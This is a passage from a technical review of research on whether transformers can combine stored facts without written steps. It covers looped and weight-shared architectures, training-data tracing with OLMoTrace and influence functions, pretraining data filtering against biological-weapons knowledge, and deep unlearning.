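An ordinary transformer with eight layers has eight sets of weights and uses each once per token. A looped transformer might have only four. It runs its input through the four layers, feeds the resulting states back into the first layer, and runs them through the same four again before it emits a token. If *f* stands for the whole stack of layers and *h*₀ for the states at the start, each loop computes

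*h*ᵣ₊₁ = *f*(*h*ᵣ)

and the model reads the next token off the states after the last loop. Four layers looped twice make a computation as deep as eight separate layers, with half the weights.

Suppose the question is "Ann, boss, home town". In the first loop, the layers look up Ann's boss, and the state at "boss" then encodes Ben. In the second loop, the state at "home town" takes in Ben from the state at "boss". The second loop uses the same weights that store the fact "Ben, home town, Cork", so it can supply Cork without a second copy of the fact.

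Wang and colleagues tried a version of this in 2024 by giving the two halves of their network the same weights, and the network learned to combine isolated facts. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, tested the idea more fully in a world of the same size, with 2,000 entities and 5% of the facts isolated. They trained a four-layer network with one, two, four or eight loops. With one loop, which makes it an ordinary transformer, the network never learned to combine two isolated facts. With two loops, it learned to do so after about 7,000 passes through the training text, and with four loops after about 2,000. As in earlier experiments, the network first memorised its training text and then learned to combine exposed facts. It learned to combine isolated facts last.

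They also trained an ordinary eight-layer network, which does as much computation as four layers looped twice. It could identify the bridge even when the first fact was isolated, but it couldn't do the second lookup, however long they trained it. The back-patching experiments couldn't show whether a model needed more layers or another chance to use the facts in its lower ones, but in these small networks, extra layers without shared weights did not help.

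### Longer chains than the training text contained

In their other experiment, Kohli and colleagues used chains of many facts in a smaller world of 200 entities with ten relations each. They started by training the network on single facts and two-step questions. Whenever it passed 95% accuracy on new questions of the current length, they added questions one step longer, with 15,000 practice questions for each length. A network trained with eight loops learned chains of up to 16 facts.

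That is very few practice questions, given that this world has 200 × 10³ = 200,000 possible three-step questions and 2 × 10¹⁸ possible 16-step questions. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, an ordinary network needed several times more practice questions for each step added to the questions. The two studies are hard to compare, because Kohli and colleagues trained for much longer. One of their networks took over 1.3 million training steps to learn chains of up to four facts, then learned chains of up to 19 with few additional training steps. They conclude that discovering the rule is the hard part, and that the network can then extend it with little more training.

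Kohli and colleagues trained several networks on chains of up to 12 facts and tested them on longer ones. Every network struggled when it ran the same number of loops as in training. With more loops at test time, the network trained with six loops could handle chains of 14 facts, and the one trained with eight could handle 19. A network trained with a randomly varying number of loops, between two and eight, also reached 19. All these chains consisted of exposed facts, so the result shows that more loops let a network follow longer chains, but not that a network can chain many isolated facts.

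Additional loops eventually make the network's predictions worse, which the researchers call overthinking. After each loop, they measured how far the right answer's score exceeded that of the highest-scoring wrong answer. This margin rose to a peak and then fell, and the peak was lower for longer chains. The network therefore has to stop near the peak. An existing rule stops the network when its prediction hardly changes between loops, but in these experiments it often did so too soon, while the prediction was still uncertain. Requiring the prediction to be confident as well worked better.

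### Sharing weights between two halves of a network

The main remedy in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* is to give the upper half of the network the same weights as the lower half, so that the input passes through the same layers twice. The table shows the accuracy of two network designs on the two kinds of question that ordinary networks almost never answered correctly. One version of the experiment used invented symbols, and the other used real facts.

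| Question | Invented, GPT-2 design | Invented, Llama design | Real, GPT-2 design | Real, Llama design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed fact, then isolated fact | 97% | 83% | 79% | 74% |
| Two isolated facts | 84% | 54% | 66% | 62% |

Elsewhere, the paper reports a lower accuracy of about 60% for two isolated facts. Accuracy also depended on network size, and a version with only four layers reached about 10%. In an earlier study that the paper cites, training with the intermediate step written out did better still, reaching nearly 100% on the same kind of question.

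Evidence from inside the network suggests why sharing weights helps. The researchers compared the state that encodes Ben in a two-hop question, as it enters the second half of the network, with the state that forms when the network reads the word "Ben". The two pointed in similar directions in the shared network, with a cosine similarity of 0.81, but the similarity was about zero in the ordinary network. Because the same weights process both states, training pushes the shared network to represent Ben in a similar way each time.

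The researchers also tried to get the same benefit without sharing weights, by training the upper half of an ordinary network on all the single facts, with the words fed straight into layer 5. The model then correctly answered almost every question that went from an exposed fact to an isolated one, which again suggests that the upper layers had lacked the second fact. But accuracy on questions that combined two isolated facts reached only about 4%, and accuracy on questions that went from an isolated fact to an exposed one fell from over 80% to about 6%. A gentler version that trained each half separately raised these last two figures to 15% and 25%. Sharing weights worked better than either method, probably because it aligns the two halves as well as giving the upper one the facts.

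The real facts came from Wikidata5M, a large database about people and other things. The researchers picked 100 well-connected people and everything linked to them, which gave about 15,000 entities. They capped how often any one answer could follow a given pair of relations, so that the network could not score well by guessing from the wording. They deliberately chose this densely connected part of the database to get 7.2 combined examples per exposed fact, compared with about 0.5 in a common collection of real two-hop questions. The training text therefore gives a network far more practice at combining facts than ordinary text probably would.

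### A bridge in the wrong form

Looped networks can still fail to combine facts, even though looping should solve the problem of depth. *DiscoLoop* (Fu, Guo et al., 2026) introduced a harder test with two invented worlds that had the same 50 relations but different entities, 500 in each. The training text contained every individual fact from both worlds, plus 10,000 examples that combined facts from the first world only. A network with two loops learned all of this text, then answered 71.1% of new questions about the first world but only 8.3% about the second.

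The network had learned to use its loops as intended. After one loop, it could recall every individual fact but answered only 8.8% of the combined questions it was trained on. After the second, it answered all of them. It also found the right bridge, to which the logit lens gave a probability of almost exactly 1 in both worlds. But the state that held the bridge had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to that entity's embedding, the list of numbers the network starts from when it reads the entity as a word. The layers therefore receive clean embeddings in the first loop but states that only partly resemble them in the second.

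Fu and colleagues tested whether this mismatch caused the failures by correcting it without any further training. Between the two loops, they changed the state at "boss" to a mixture:

new state = (1 − α) × old state + α × embedding of the most likely word

With α = 0.1, accuracy on the second world rose from 8.3% to 25.9%. With α at about 0.5, it was close to 100% in both worlds. The facts and the weights hadn't changed, so the old form of the bridge must have been the main obstacle. This supports Balesni and colleagues' guess about the bridge's two roles. The correction does the same job as a chain of thought, but without written steps.

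Their looped design, DiscoLoop, includes the correction. After every loop but the last, it calculates the probability of every word at each position, averages the words' embeddings weighted by probability, and adds the average to the state. It reached almost perfect accuracy in both worlds, and about 95% on isolated facts when the researchers wrote the facts and questions in English. On chains of three isolated facts, it reached roughly 65%, while plain loops and an ordinary network stayed near zero.

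Plain loops handled isolated facts for Kohli and colleagues but not for Fu and colleagues, probably in part because the two networks had different amounts of practice. Kohli and colleagues' network trained on 7.2 combined examples per exposed fact, and Fu and colleagues' trained on two. Zhang and Chen also found that a looped network failed on isolated facts with two or four combined sentences per fact. The isolated facts differed too. In Kohli and colleagues' world, an isolated fact about Ben sat among many exposed facts about him, so the network had practice in using Ben as a bridge. No entity in Fu and colleagues' second world had been a bridge in training. For obscure subjects, ordinary text is probably more like this second world, so plain loops may help less there than Kohli and colleagues' result suggests.

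### Single facts in the position of a second step

If the layers of an ordinary network never learn to use an isolated fact as a second step, changing the training text might teach them to. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (Venuto and Venuto, 2026) tested this with a standard eight-layer network without loops. In the two-hop question "Ann, boss, home town", the network has to look up the home town of Ann's boss, Ben, when it reaches the third symbol. When it learns the single fact from "Ben, home town", the lookup happens at the second symbol. The training text therefore included each single fact a second time with a meaningless symbol in front, as in "blank, Ben, home town, Cork". This puts Ben where "boss" stands in the question, so the lookup happens at the third symbol in both cases.

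They kept the same combined examples, all made from exposed facts. In a world of 200 entities with 20 relations each, the network eventually correctly answered every test question that combined two isolated facts. With the original training text, its accuracy on these questions had stayed near zero. They then removed one component at a time.

- When only the isolated facts appeared in the new format, the network still failed to combine them. The new position is therefore not enough on its own, and the exposed facts have to share it.
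- When all the exposed facts but only some of the isolated ones appeared in the new format, the network gained only part of the ability.
- When the researchers removed the combined examples, the network could not combine any facts, including exposed ones.

The researchers hypothesize that the exposed facts serve as a link because they appear both in combined examples and in the new format. The network would then learn to treat a fact in the new format as a second step, and the isolated facts would benefit because they share that format. The results of removing each ingredient fit this explanation.

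The method adds only one line per fact, far less text than writing out the conclusions. Venuto and Venuto rewrote the isolated facts too, so their results are compatible with those of Karmim and colleagues, who added nine kinds of text about only the exposed half of their invented people and found that none helped the unexposed half.

The evidence is weaker for a larger world with 2,000 entities and 200 relations, where accuracy on isolated facts rose much later and had not reached 100% when training ended. Venuto and Venuto expect that it would reach 100% with more training, but they lacked the computing power to check. When only some of the isolated facts were in the new format, the larger network did not learn to combine isolated facts at all. The format may also help less with ordinary text, which already states facts at many positions in a document. If large models still fail to combine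 such facts, position is unlikely to be the reason. Venuto and Venuto also doubt that their exact format would work in more complex settings.

### The identity bridge: inference or shortcut

Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, propose an even smaller change. For every bridge entity, they add a training example in which the network reads the entity and must output it, so that "Ben" leads to "Ben". This identity bridge is meant to teach the network that the Ben it outputs as Ann's boss is the same as the Ben it reads in a fact about his home town. In the simplest version of their world, with one kind of first relation, networks of several designs trained this way answered nearly all two-hop questions correctly, although their training text contained no combined examples.

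The researchers think that most of these answers are not two-step inferences. Their main evidence is that a one-layer network also succeeds, even though it only adds up a fixed set of scores for each word it reads and has no second layer in which to use the bridge.

Huang and colleagues' calculation for Alice and Bob shows how this can happen. Consider a table with rows for Ann and Ben and columns for the answers "Ben" and "Cork". The fact about Ann's boss gives her row a 1 under "Ben", and the fact about Ben's home town gives his row a 1 under "Cork". The identity bridge gives Ben's row a 1 under "Ben". Ann's score under "Cork" is an unknown *x*. This is the same table as for Alice and Bob, so training that keeps its nuclear norm small will again set *x* to 1 and associate Ann with Cork directly.

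Without the identity bridge, Ben's score under "Ben" is also an unknown number, *y*, and the square of the norm is

2 + *x*² + *y*² + 2|1 − *xy*|

This equals 4 when *x* and *y* are both 0 or both 1, so nothing leads the network to associate Ann with Cork. Lin and colleagues prove the corresponding result for their simplest world, where the one-layer network answers every two-hop question correctly if it has the identity bridge and gets them all wrong if it doesn't.

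The shortcut becomes less useful when people have many relations. If Ann has a boss, a mother and a teacher from different towns, her row needs a high score for each town, and a network that only adds up scores can't match each town to its relation. When the researchers raised the number of first relations from one to nine, accuracy fell in both the one-layer network and full-sized designs. Venuto and Venuto tried the identity bridge in their own world, with 20 relations at each step and no combined examples, and accuracy stayed at zero. They warn that their world differs too much from the original for this to be an exact replication.

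*Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves that identity bridges are necessary for two-hop answers in another simplified network, which appears to support the other side of the dispute. But it attributes their effect to the representation of the person in the question becoming aligned with that of the bridge. If Ann's representation comes to resemble Ben's, the network can answer with Ben's home town without ever looking up Ann's boss, which is hard to distinguish from the shortcut.

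Lin and colleagues also looked for the shortcut in large pretrained models. They fine-tuned the models on single facts only, then gave them prompts with the first relation missing, such as a novel's title followed by "was born in the city of". When a model had answered the full question correctly, it also tended to give the author's birthplace a high probability here. The researchers take this as a sign that the model links the novel directly to the city. This is weak evidence, because a model that does reason through the author might fill in the missing relation, as a person would.

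The identity bridge may still allow some form of inference. When the researchers started training from very small weights or used stronger weight decay, accuracy in the harder worlds recovered considerably. The state at "boss" then moved closer to the state for Ben himself, as expected if the network identifies him before it answers. Lin and colleagues think ordinary pretraining already teaches models something like an identity bridge, since copying and restating text is so common. This might be one reason OLMo could use new facts in a chain when the small networks could not.

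### The remedies compared

| Remedy | What changes | Which questions improve | Where researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loops (Kohli and colleagues) | The same layers run several times | Chains of two isolated facts, and chains of exposed facts longer than those in training | Invented worlds of 200 and 2,000 entities |
| Shared halves (*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*) | The upper half uses the lower half's weights | Questions that end with an isolated fact, though not all of them | An invented world of 2,000 entities and about 15,000 real entities from a database |
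| DiscoLoop (Fu and colleagues) | Loops, with the likely bridge added back as a word embedding | Chains of two isolated facts and many chains of three | Invented worlds of 500 entities, and ordinary text without a two-hop test |
| Position-aligned facts (Venuto and Venuto) | Every single fact also appears where a second step would be | Chains of two isolated facts | An invented world of 200 entities, with incomplete success at 2,000 |
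| Identity bridge (Lin and colleagues) | Each bridge entity also leads to itself in the text | Two-hop questions with no combined examples in training, probably by a shortcut | Invented worlds with one to nine first relations |

Both explanations therefore have support. As the depth explanation predicts, an ordinary network still fails when it is only given more layers, while a looped one can succeed. DiscoLoop shows that a network with access to every fact can still fail because of the form in which it holds the bridge. The results with position-aligned facts show that, at least in a small and dense world, an ordinary transformer can learn to use isolated facts if its training text presents them suitably, so architecture is not an absolute barrier.

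### Looped models trained on ordinary text

Researchers have trained looped language models on ordinary text, but mostly to see whether they perform better in general. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I* (2026) describes two main designs. Ouro loops its whole stack of layers. Huginn loops only a middle block, between opening and closing layers that run once, and feeds the original input into the block again on each loop. In the paper's comparisons of ordinary dense models, the full Huginn design did better on all ten benchmarks, and the separate opening and closing layers brought the clearest gains. This design might have a disadvantage for combining facts, because a fact stored only in the opening layers would again be usable at just one depth. The small looped networks had no such layers.

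Fu and colleagues trained three looped models with 440 million weights on 20 billion tokens, mostly educational web pages and mathematical text. DiscoLoop averaged 50.5 on seven general benchmarks, against 49.3 for plain loops, which shows that the change does not harm ordinary training. However, the comparison included no model without loops, and none of the benchmarks was designed to test whether a model can combine stored facts without writing out intermediate steps.

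*Closing the Loop* (2026) compared a looped model of 1.4 billion weights with an ordinary one that had the same number of weights and the same training text. The looped model did better on all 12 benchmarks, by 14 points on school mathematics problems and by 22 on a reading test that requires some calculation. It also did several times as much computation per token, so adding depth without a loop would probably have given some of the same advantage. Kohli and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that compared looped and ordinary models of equal depth. After training on 250 billion tokens, the looped models were better suited to reasoning but worse at memorising and at predicting text in general. At equal depth, a looped model has fewer weights in which to store facts, so a loop can make each stored fact more useful but leave the model with fewer of them.

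*Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on two-hop questions. It tested two pretrained Ouro models, which loop four times and produce a readable prediction after each loop. The prompts described whose box held what. After one loop, both models could answer nearly every one-step question, such as what is in a particular box. On two-step questions, the first-loop prediction was wrong 42% of the time for the model with 1.4 billion weights and 35% of the time for the one with 2.6 billion. The paper proposes that later loops redirect the model's attention to the second fact. But all the facts were in the prompt, so the models did not have to recall any from their weights. This makes the result weak evidence on whether loops could explain GPT-6 Astra's long chains of stored facts.

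*Closing the Loop* also converted an ordinary model, Qwen3 with 1.7 billion weights, into a looped one by continuing its training. The looped model did better on most benchmarks than a copy trained further on the same text without loops. This allows a cleaner experiment, because both copies learned their facts from the same pretraining text. So far they have been compared on mathematics, code and general knowledge. The evidence that loops let a network combine facts that appeared only separately in its training text still comes from the invented worlds and from the small, dense set of real facts in Wikidata5M.

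## Searching, tracing and filtering the training data

Unlike researchers who train models on facts about an invented world, outsiders rarely know what a large model was trained on, so it may have either inferred a correct answer or copied it from a document. A few developers publish their training data, which lets researchers search it for an answer, estimate which documents contributed to the answer, or delete some documents and train a new model on the rest.

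### Looking for an answer's words

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for OLMo, its family of open models. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that finds passages in an OLMo model's replies that appear word for word in that data. For a model with 32 billion weights, the data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

The tool needs only a few seconds because the researchers sort the text beforehand. They list every position in it in dictionary order of the words that follow, so all the occurrences of a phrase end up side by side. A search that halves the list at each step can reach any of its 4.6 trillion entries in about 42 steps. The tool keeps long matches made up of unusual words, since a match on a common phrase means little, and shows up to ten documents for each.

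When an OLMo model linked the Space Needle to the 1962 World's Fair, the tool found the same words in its training documents, so the model had no need to infer the fact. When a model solving a competition problem calculated that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten, the tool also found that line in the training text. But a model that can do the arithmetic would write the line even if it had never seen it. Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not show that a document caused the reply.

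A failed search proves only that no document contains those words in that order. One document may give the height of Everest as 29,029 feet, another may give it as 8,848 metres, and a table may list it as a bare number in a column. Even small changes can hide a source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on copied code with renamed variables. The tool worked on excerpts of seven tokens, but longer ones broke into short fragments that many documents share, and the true source no longer ranked first.

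A search can also miss facts that are stated in another language. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for the answers to factual questions in a sample of training documents and often found them in other languages, such as Spanish or Portuguese. They searched for keywords and checked the results by hand, then had a language model read the documents. The model found all the answers they had already found, and more. To test whether a model transfers a fact from one language to another, researchers can delete the fact from the training data in one of the languages. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) describes such an experiment for Persian, with a control that removes other sentences at random to separate the effect of losing the fact from the effect of losing text.

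Searching for two names in the same document avoids some of these problems, because rewording is less likely to change names than sentences. SOCRATES used this kind of search to exclude questions whose head and answer appeared together. But a document can refer to people without naming them. Cohen, Carré and colleagues replaced the names in a model's pretraining text so that it would learn fewer facts. Their paper, *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026), acknowledges that a sentence about the birthplace of the 44th president still reveals a fact about him. A search that finds nothing is therefore stronger evidence of inference when it covers more names, languages and descriptions, but it cannot completely rule out that the model read the answer.

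### Estimating which documents mattered

A document can also help a model answer a question without containing any of the answer's words. The direct way to measure a document's effect would be to remove it, retrain the model and see how the answer changes. Doing this for billions of documents would take too much computation, so researchers estimate the effect with influence functions, a method from statistics.

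A model with a single weight shows how the estimate works. Suppose its training data are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, and it learns to predict their average, 4. Without the 10 it would have learned 2, so deleting the 10 lowers the prediction by 2. An influence function estimates this without retraining. It takes the distance between 10 and 4 and divides by the number of examples, which gives 1.5. The error shrinks as the number of examples grows. For a model with many weights, the influence of a document *z* on an answer *q* is

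influence ≈ *g*(*q*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*(*z*)

where *g* records how the loss on a piece of text changes as each weight changes, and *H* records how sharply the total training loss curves. A document gets a high score if learning to predict it better would also make the answer more likely.

With billions of weights, *H* is far too large to compute, so researchers approximate it. In 2023, Grosse, Bae and colleagues did this for models with up to 52 billion weights in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. No one had previously applied the method to a language model with as many as 810 million weights. In larger models, the influential documents were related to the answer more abstractly. The patterns changed so much with size that the researchers were unsure whether their conclusions held for the still larger assistant whose replies they were studying.

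Ruis and colleagues used the method to compare how models recall facts with how they reason. They took two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, trained on the same data. Ranking all the data for a single question would have taken about as much compute as pretraining, so they sampled 5 million documents of 512 tokens each. They estimated how much each document had influenced the answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions asked for two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line or the solution of an equation, and the models wrote out their steps.

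They then looked for the answers in the 500 most influential documents for each question, the top 0.01% of the sample.

| Questions | Answer found, 7 billion weights | Answer found, 35 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning | 7.4% | 0% |

The larger model's factual questions were more obscure, which probably explains its lower figure. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, Ruis and colleagues found steps of the answer in lower-ranked documents, so the reasoning answers were not simply missing from the sample.

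The documents that ranked high for reasoning questions often explained a method. Documents showing how to compute a slope, in mathematical notation or code, appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others, even when the numbers differed, while the models relied on separate documents for most factual questions. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models had learned procedures from many documents instead of retrieving answers.

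This is good evidence that a model can produce answers it never read, but it concerns answers with written steps, not latent ones. The sample was also a small part of the training data, so it could have missed the relevant documents if the models relied on a few rare ones for their reasoning, though such reliance seems unlikely for simple arithmetic. The estimates left out attention, which matters a great deal for combining facts.

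### How far to trust the estimates

Ruis and colleagues tested the method by removing the documents it ranked highest from a fine-tuning set and retraining a model with 7 billion weights. Accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of documents at random. But Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that the method performed poorly in most of the settings they tried. They blame errors in approximating *H* and uncertainty about whether training has finished. Their most basic objection is that a change in a model's weights does not necessarily produce a corresponding change in its behaviour.

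Repetition also makes tracing harder. If a thousand documents state that Paris is in France, deleting one changes almost nothing, so each has an influence near zero even though together they taught the model the fact. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that redundant and distracting documents both make it harder to trace an answer to its sources.

*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether influence functions can find the sentences a network learned a fact from. The team trained small networks on text with and without the sentences about particular facts, so they knew which facts a network had learned from those sentences. Of the ten sentences that one common version of the method ranked as most influential for each fact, only 19% mentioned both parts of the fact, such as Paris and France, and 66%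 mentioned just one.

A network may well learn something from sentences that mention only Paris, which are far more common. But some of the high scores came from the method itself, which gave too much weight to very short sentences such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." This makes it hard to use influence functions to tell whether a model composed a two-hop answer. In principle, the documents that state each single fact should rank high for a composed answer, and those that mention the head and the answer together should rank high for a memorised one. A method that has trouble finding the sentences behind a single fact probably can't tell these cases apart.

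### Deleting the sentences that state a fact

Researchers can avoid the approximation by retraining without the text, which is practical for small networks. Sindlinger and colleagues trained a small network on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia and tested it on 3,221 facts whose two parts appeared together at least ten times in the text. For each fact the network had learned, they deleted every sentence that mentioned both parts, and sentences that mentioned only one part unless that part was very common. They then trained a second network on what remained.

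The first network got 20.5% of the facts right, or about 660, and the second scored 3.2 points lower. The second network failed on 261 of those 660 facts, but it got about 160 right that the first had missed, partly because deleting sentences removes competing answers. Without the sentences about Warsaw, for example, a network may be more likely to name Prague as the Czech capital. The second network still got about 400 of the 660 facts right, or 60%, without the sentences that most directly taught them.

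Not all 400 can be counted as inferences. The filter worked on single sentences and could miss a fact stated under an unusual name. The network also chose its answer from a list of 5 to 60 candidates, so it could sometimes succeed by guessing a common one, although it had to pick the same answer under three wordings. Some of the facts may have come from related facts left in the text, which would be closer to inference. *Rewriting History* (2025) likewise found that removing the documents relevant to a fact usually makes a model less likely to learn it but does not always prevent learning, and that adding such documents does not guarantee learning.

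### Deleting a whole subject

Developers worried about dangerous knowledge usually want to remove a whole subject rather than a single fact. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological weapons. Their strictest filter deleted every document that contained at least two terms from a keyword list, or 8.42% of the pretraining documents. A less strict version passed some of the flagged documents to a second program, which checked whether they were about the subject.

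The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about related but less dangerous biology. Always picking the longest of the four options gets 46% of these right, so they also built versions that are harder to guess. In one, the model never sees the options together and has to give the right answer a higher probability than each wrong one. On these versions, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on other subjects did not fall.

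The filtered models seem to have lacked the knowledge, not just to have stopped expressing it. O'Brien and colleagues compared them with models trained on the full text and then put through circuit breaking, a later training step that scrambles a model's internal states on the unwanted subject. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not give the filtered models knowledge of the subject. The filtered models also withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the kind of text that had been removed, over ten times as much as earlier safeguards had. But they made good use of a passage containing the answer when it was in the prompt. Filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to reason with them, so it offers little protection if the model can look the facts up.

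Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, obtained similar results with medicine as a harmless stand-in. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, and either deleted whole medical documents or replaced only the medical words with a placeholder. The largest filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and about as well as unfiltered models on other subjects, including biology.

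Removing words worked better than removing documents. At the largest size, an unfiltered model could match the word-filtered model on medical text with about one seven-thousandth of the training computation, and the document-filtered model with about one thirtieth. Both fractions shrank as the models grew, so filtering set larger models back further. If larger models were good at inferring the missing medicine from the biology they had kept, the fractions should have risen.

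Filtering can also be combined with training that makes the model worse at the filtered subject. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained a model with 1 billion weights on filtered text and, at intervals, trained it to predict medical text worse. To match the loss of a model trained on unfiltered text on medical papers, it needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text as a model trained with filtering alone.

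Filters make mistakes, including removing useful text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites a filter that caught 98% of the unwanted documents, but only 44% of what it removed was unwanted.

### Whether the remaining hints are enough

"Connecting the Dots" raises the concern that a model could reconstruct a deleted fact from hints in the remaining text. These results don't settle that concern, because the filters deleted nearly everything on the subject, including most of the hints. Deleting only the sentences that state a dangerous fact would be closer to Sindlinger and colleagues' experiment, in which most of the facts survived.

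The test questions also matter. Some WMDP-Bio questions ask what researchers observed in a particular experiment, which a model could not deduce from general biology. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well for precise knowledge of this kind, which comes from a small share of documents, and less well for general tendencies such as toxic language. A fact that follows from several well-known principles would be a harder test for a filter.

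*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues formally that if a filter removes every harmful document, the finished weights contain no information about those particular documents. But the weights may still contain a lot of information about the harmful task, because the safe text can also supply it.

Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2 learned some basic French from English web pages that contained only occasional French phrases. This was more a case of learning from a few direct examples than of inference, but it shows why a filter that misses a few documents can fail, since a model may need only a little text.

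Researchers have shown that deleting a subject from the training data keeps models with several billion weights from learning it. The evidence that hints can be enough for a model to infer a fact comes from small networks and from fine-tuning on thousands of documents about one hidden fact. Filtering is therefore better supported for models with several billion weights. But the result may not hold for the leading models of late 2026, which are far larger, since GPT-4 inferred hidden facts better than GPT-3.5 did.

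### Deleting a fact that other facts imply

Retraining a large model to remove one fact is too expensive, so researchers have developed ways of making a finished model forget, which they call unlearning. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, point out that a model may forget a fact but keep others that imply it. Their example is the fact that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. If the model still knows that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross, anyone who asks for both facts can work out the deleted one. (The rule ignores stepchildren.)

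Suppose the model also knows that Wyatt's mother is Camila, and nothing else relevant. To remove the fact for good, a developer has to delete three facts: the original one, the one about Wyatt's mother, and either of the two about Xavier. Wu and colleagues measure the share of this set that a method deletes. A method that removes only the first two scores two thirds. Because several sets would often work, they use the one that the method comes closest to deleting. They also measure what share of all the other facts the model keeps.

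They fine-tuned four models on 700 facts about 100 invented people, 400 of them about family relationships, and used 48 rules to work out which facts follow from which. They then tried to remove 55 of the family facts, one at a time, with four methods. Gradient ascent trains the model to give the fact a lower probability, and negative preference optimisation is a more cautious version of it. The task vector method trains the model further on the fact, then subtracts the resulting change from the weights. Who's Harry Potter lowers the probability of the words that such extra training would make more likely.

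The table shows the average share of other facts that the models kept when a method had deleted at least 80% of the set it needed to delete.

| Model | Gradient ascent | Negative preference | Task vector | Who's Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 66% | 53% | 56% | 13% |
| Phi-1.5 | 62% | 41% | 56% | 21% |
| Llama 2 7B | 77% | 69% | 64% | 7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 72% | 74% | 63% | 19% |

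Even the best result, 77%, means losing about 160 of the 700 facts to remove one. Gradient ascent could delete the single fact with little damage, so the larger loss comes from also having to delete what implies it, which can be more than ten facts. Who's Harry Potter scored low because it often couldn't delete enough of the set at any setting.

Wu and colleagues tested which facts a model could still state and used rules to work out what follows from them, but they did not test whether the model drew those conclusions itself. To name Camila's child in one pass, a model would have to get from Xavier to Wyatt, which the reversal curse may prevent if the model learned only that Wyatt's father is Xavier. Deciding whether Wyatt is Camila's child would be much easier if the model could write out the steps. For privacy, it hardly matters whether the model draws the conclusion itself, because the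 person asking can do the reasoning. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) describes how someone can reconstruct a deleted fact through indirect questions, and proposes using a strong language model to do this in tests.

Unlearning is the reverse of knowledge editing, because it requires tracing a fact back to everything that implies it. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) describes a method that looks for these supporting facts and chooses which ones to remove.

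### Models whose training text stops at a date

A natural way to test inference on real discoveries would be to train a model only on text written before a certain date. For example, a model trained only on medical papers published before 1986 could be asked what might help patients with Raynaud's disease. If it suggested fish oil, as Swanson did, it could not have read the idea in his paper.

Researchers have trained models of this kind, mainly to study the past. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) describes GPT-1914, which is about as large as GPT-2 and was trained only on books published between 1880 and 1914. Modern models prompted to write as if from that period did not produce convincing text, and even fine-tuned models can include later ideas in their output. GPT-1914 avoided this problem but wrote less fluently.

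*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests several such models on 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. It measures each model's surprise, meaning how little probability the model gives to a description of the event and its year. Surprise starts to rise shortly before the training text's end date and stays higher for later events. The test is meant to detect leaks, such as a modern account of an event that has slipped into the old text.

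Events suit that purpose because a model could not deduce the year of a later battle from older books, so a right answer usually points to a leak or a lucky guess. With a discovery, a right answer might also be an inference, but a tester would have to rule out leaks before claiming that. Leaks are hard to rule out from the model alone. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) looked for the cutoff in a model of classical Chinese by comparing its surprise at yearly chronicles with that of modern models. The difference began to grow gradually before 1840, partly because the court chronicles that make up much of the model's later training text end in 1820. Models trained on other collections of old text showed a similar rise, whether or not those collections ended in 1840.

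A test on discoveries would also need a more capable model than GPT-1914. Networks of its size are poor at combining facts even when every premise is in their training text, so if one failed to suggest fish oil, that would be only weak evidence that the older papers didn't contain enough to infer it.
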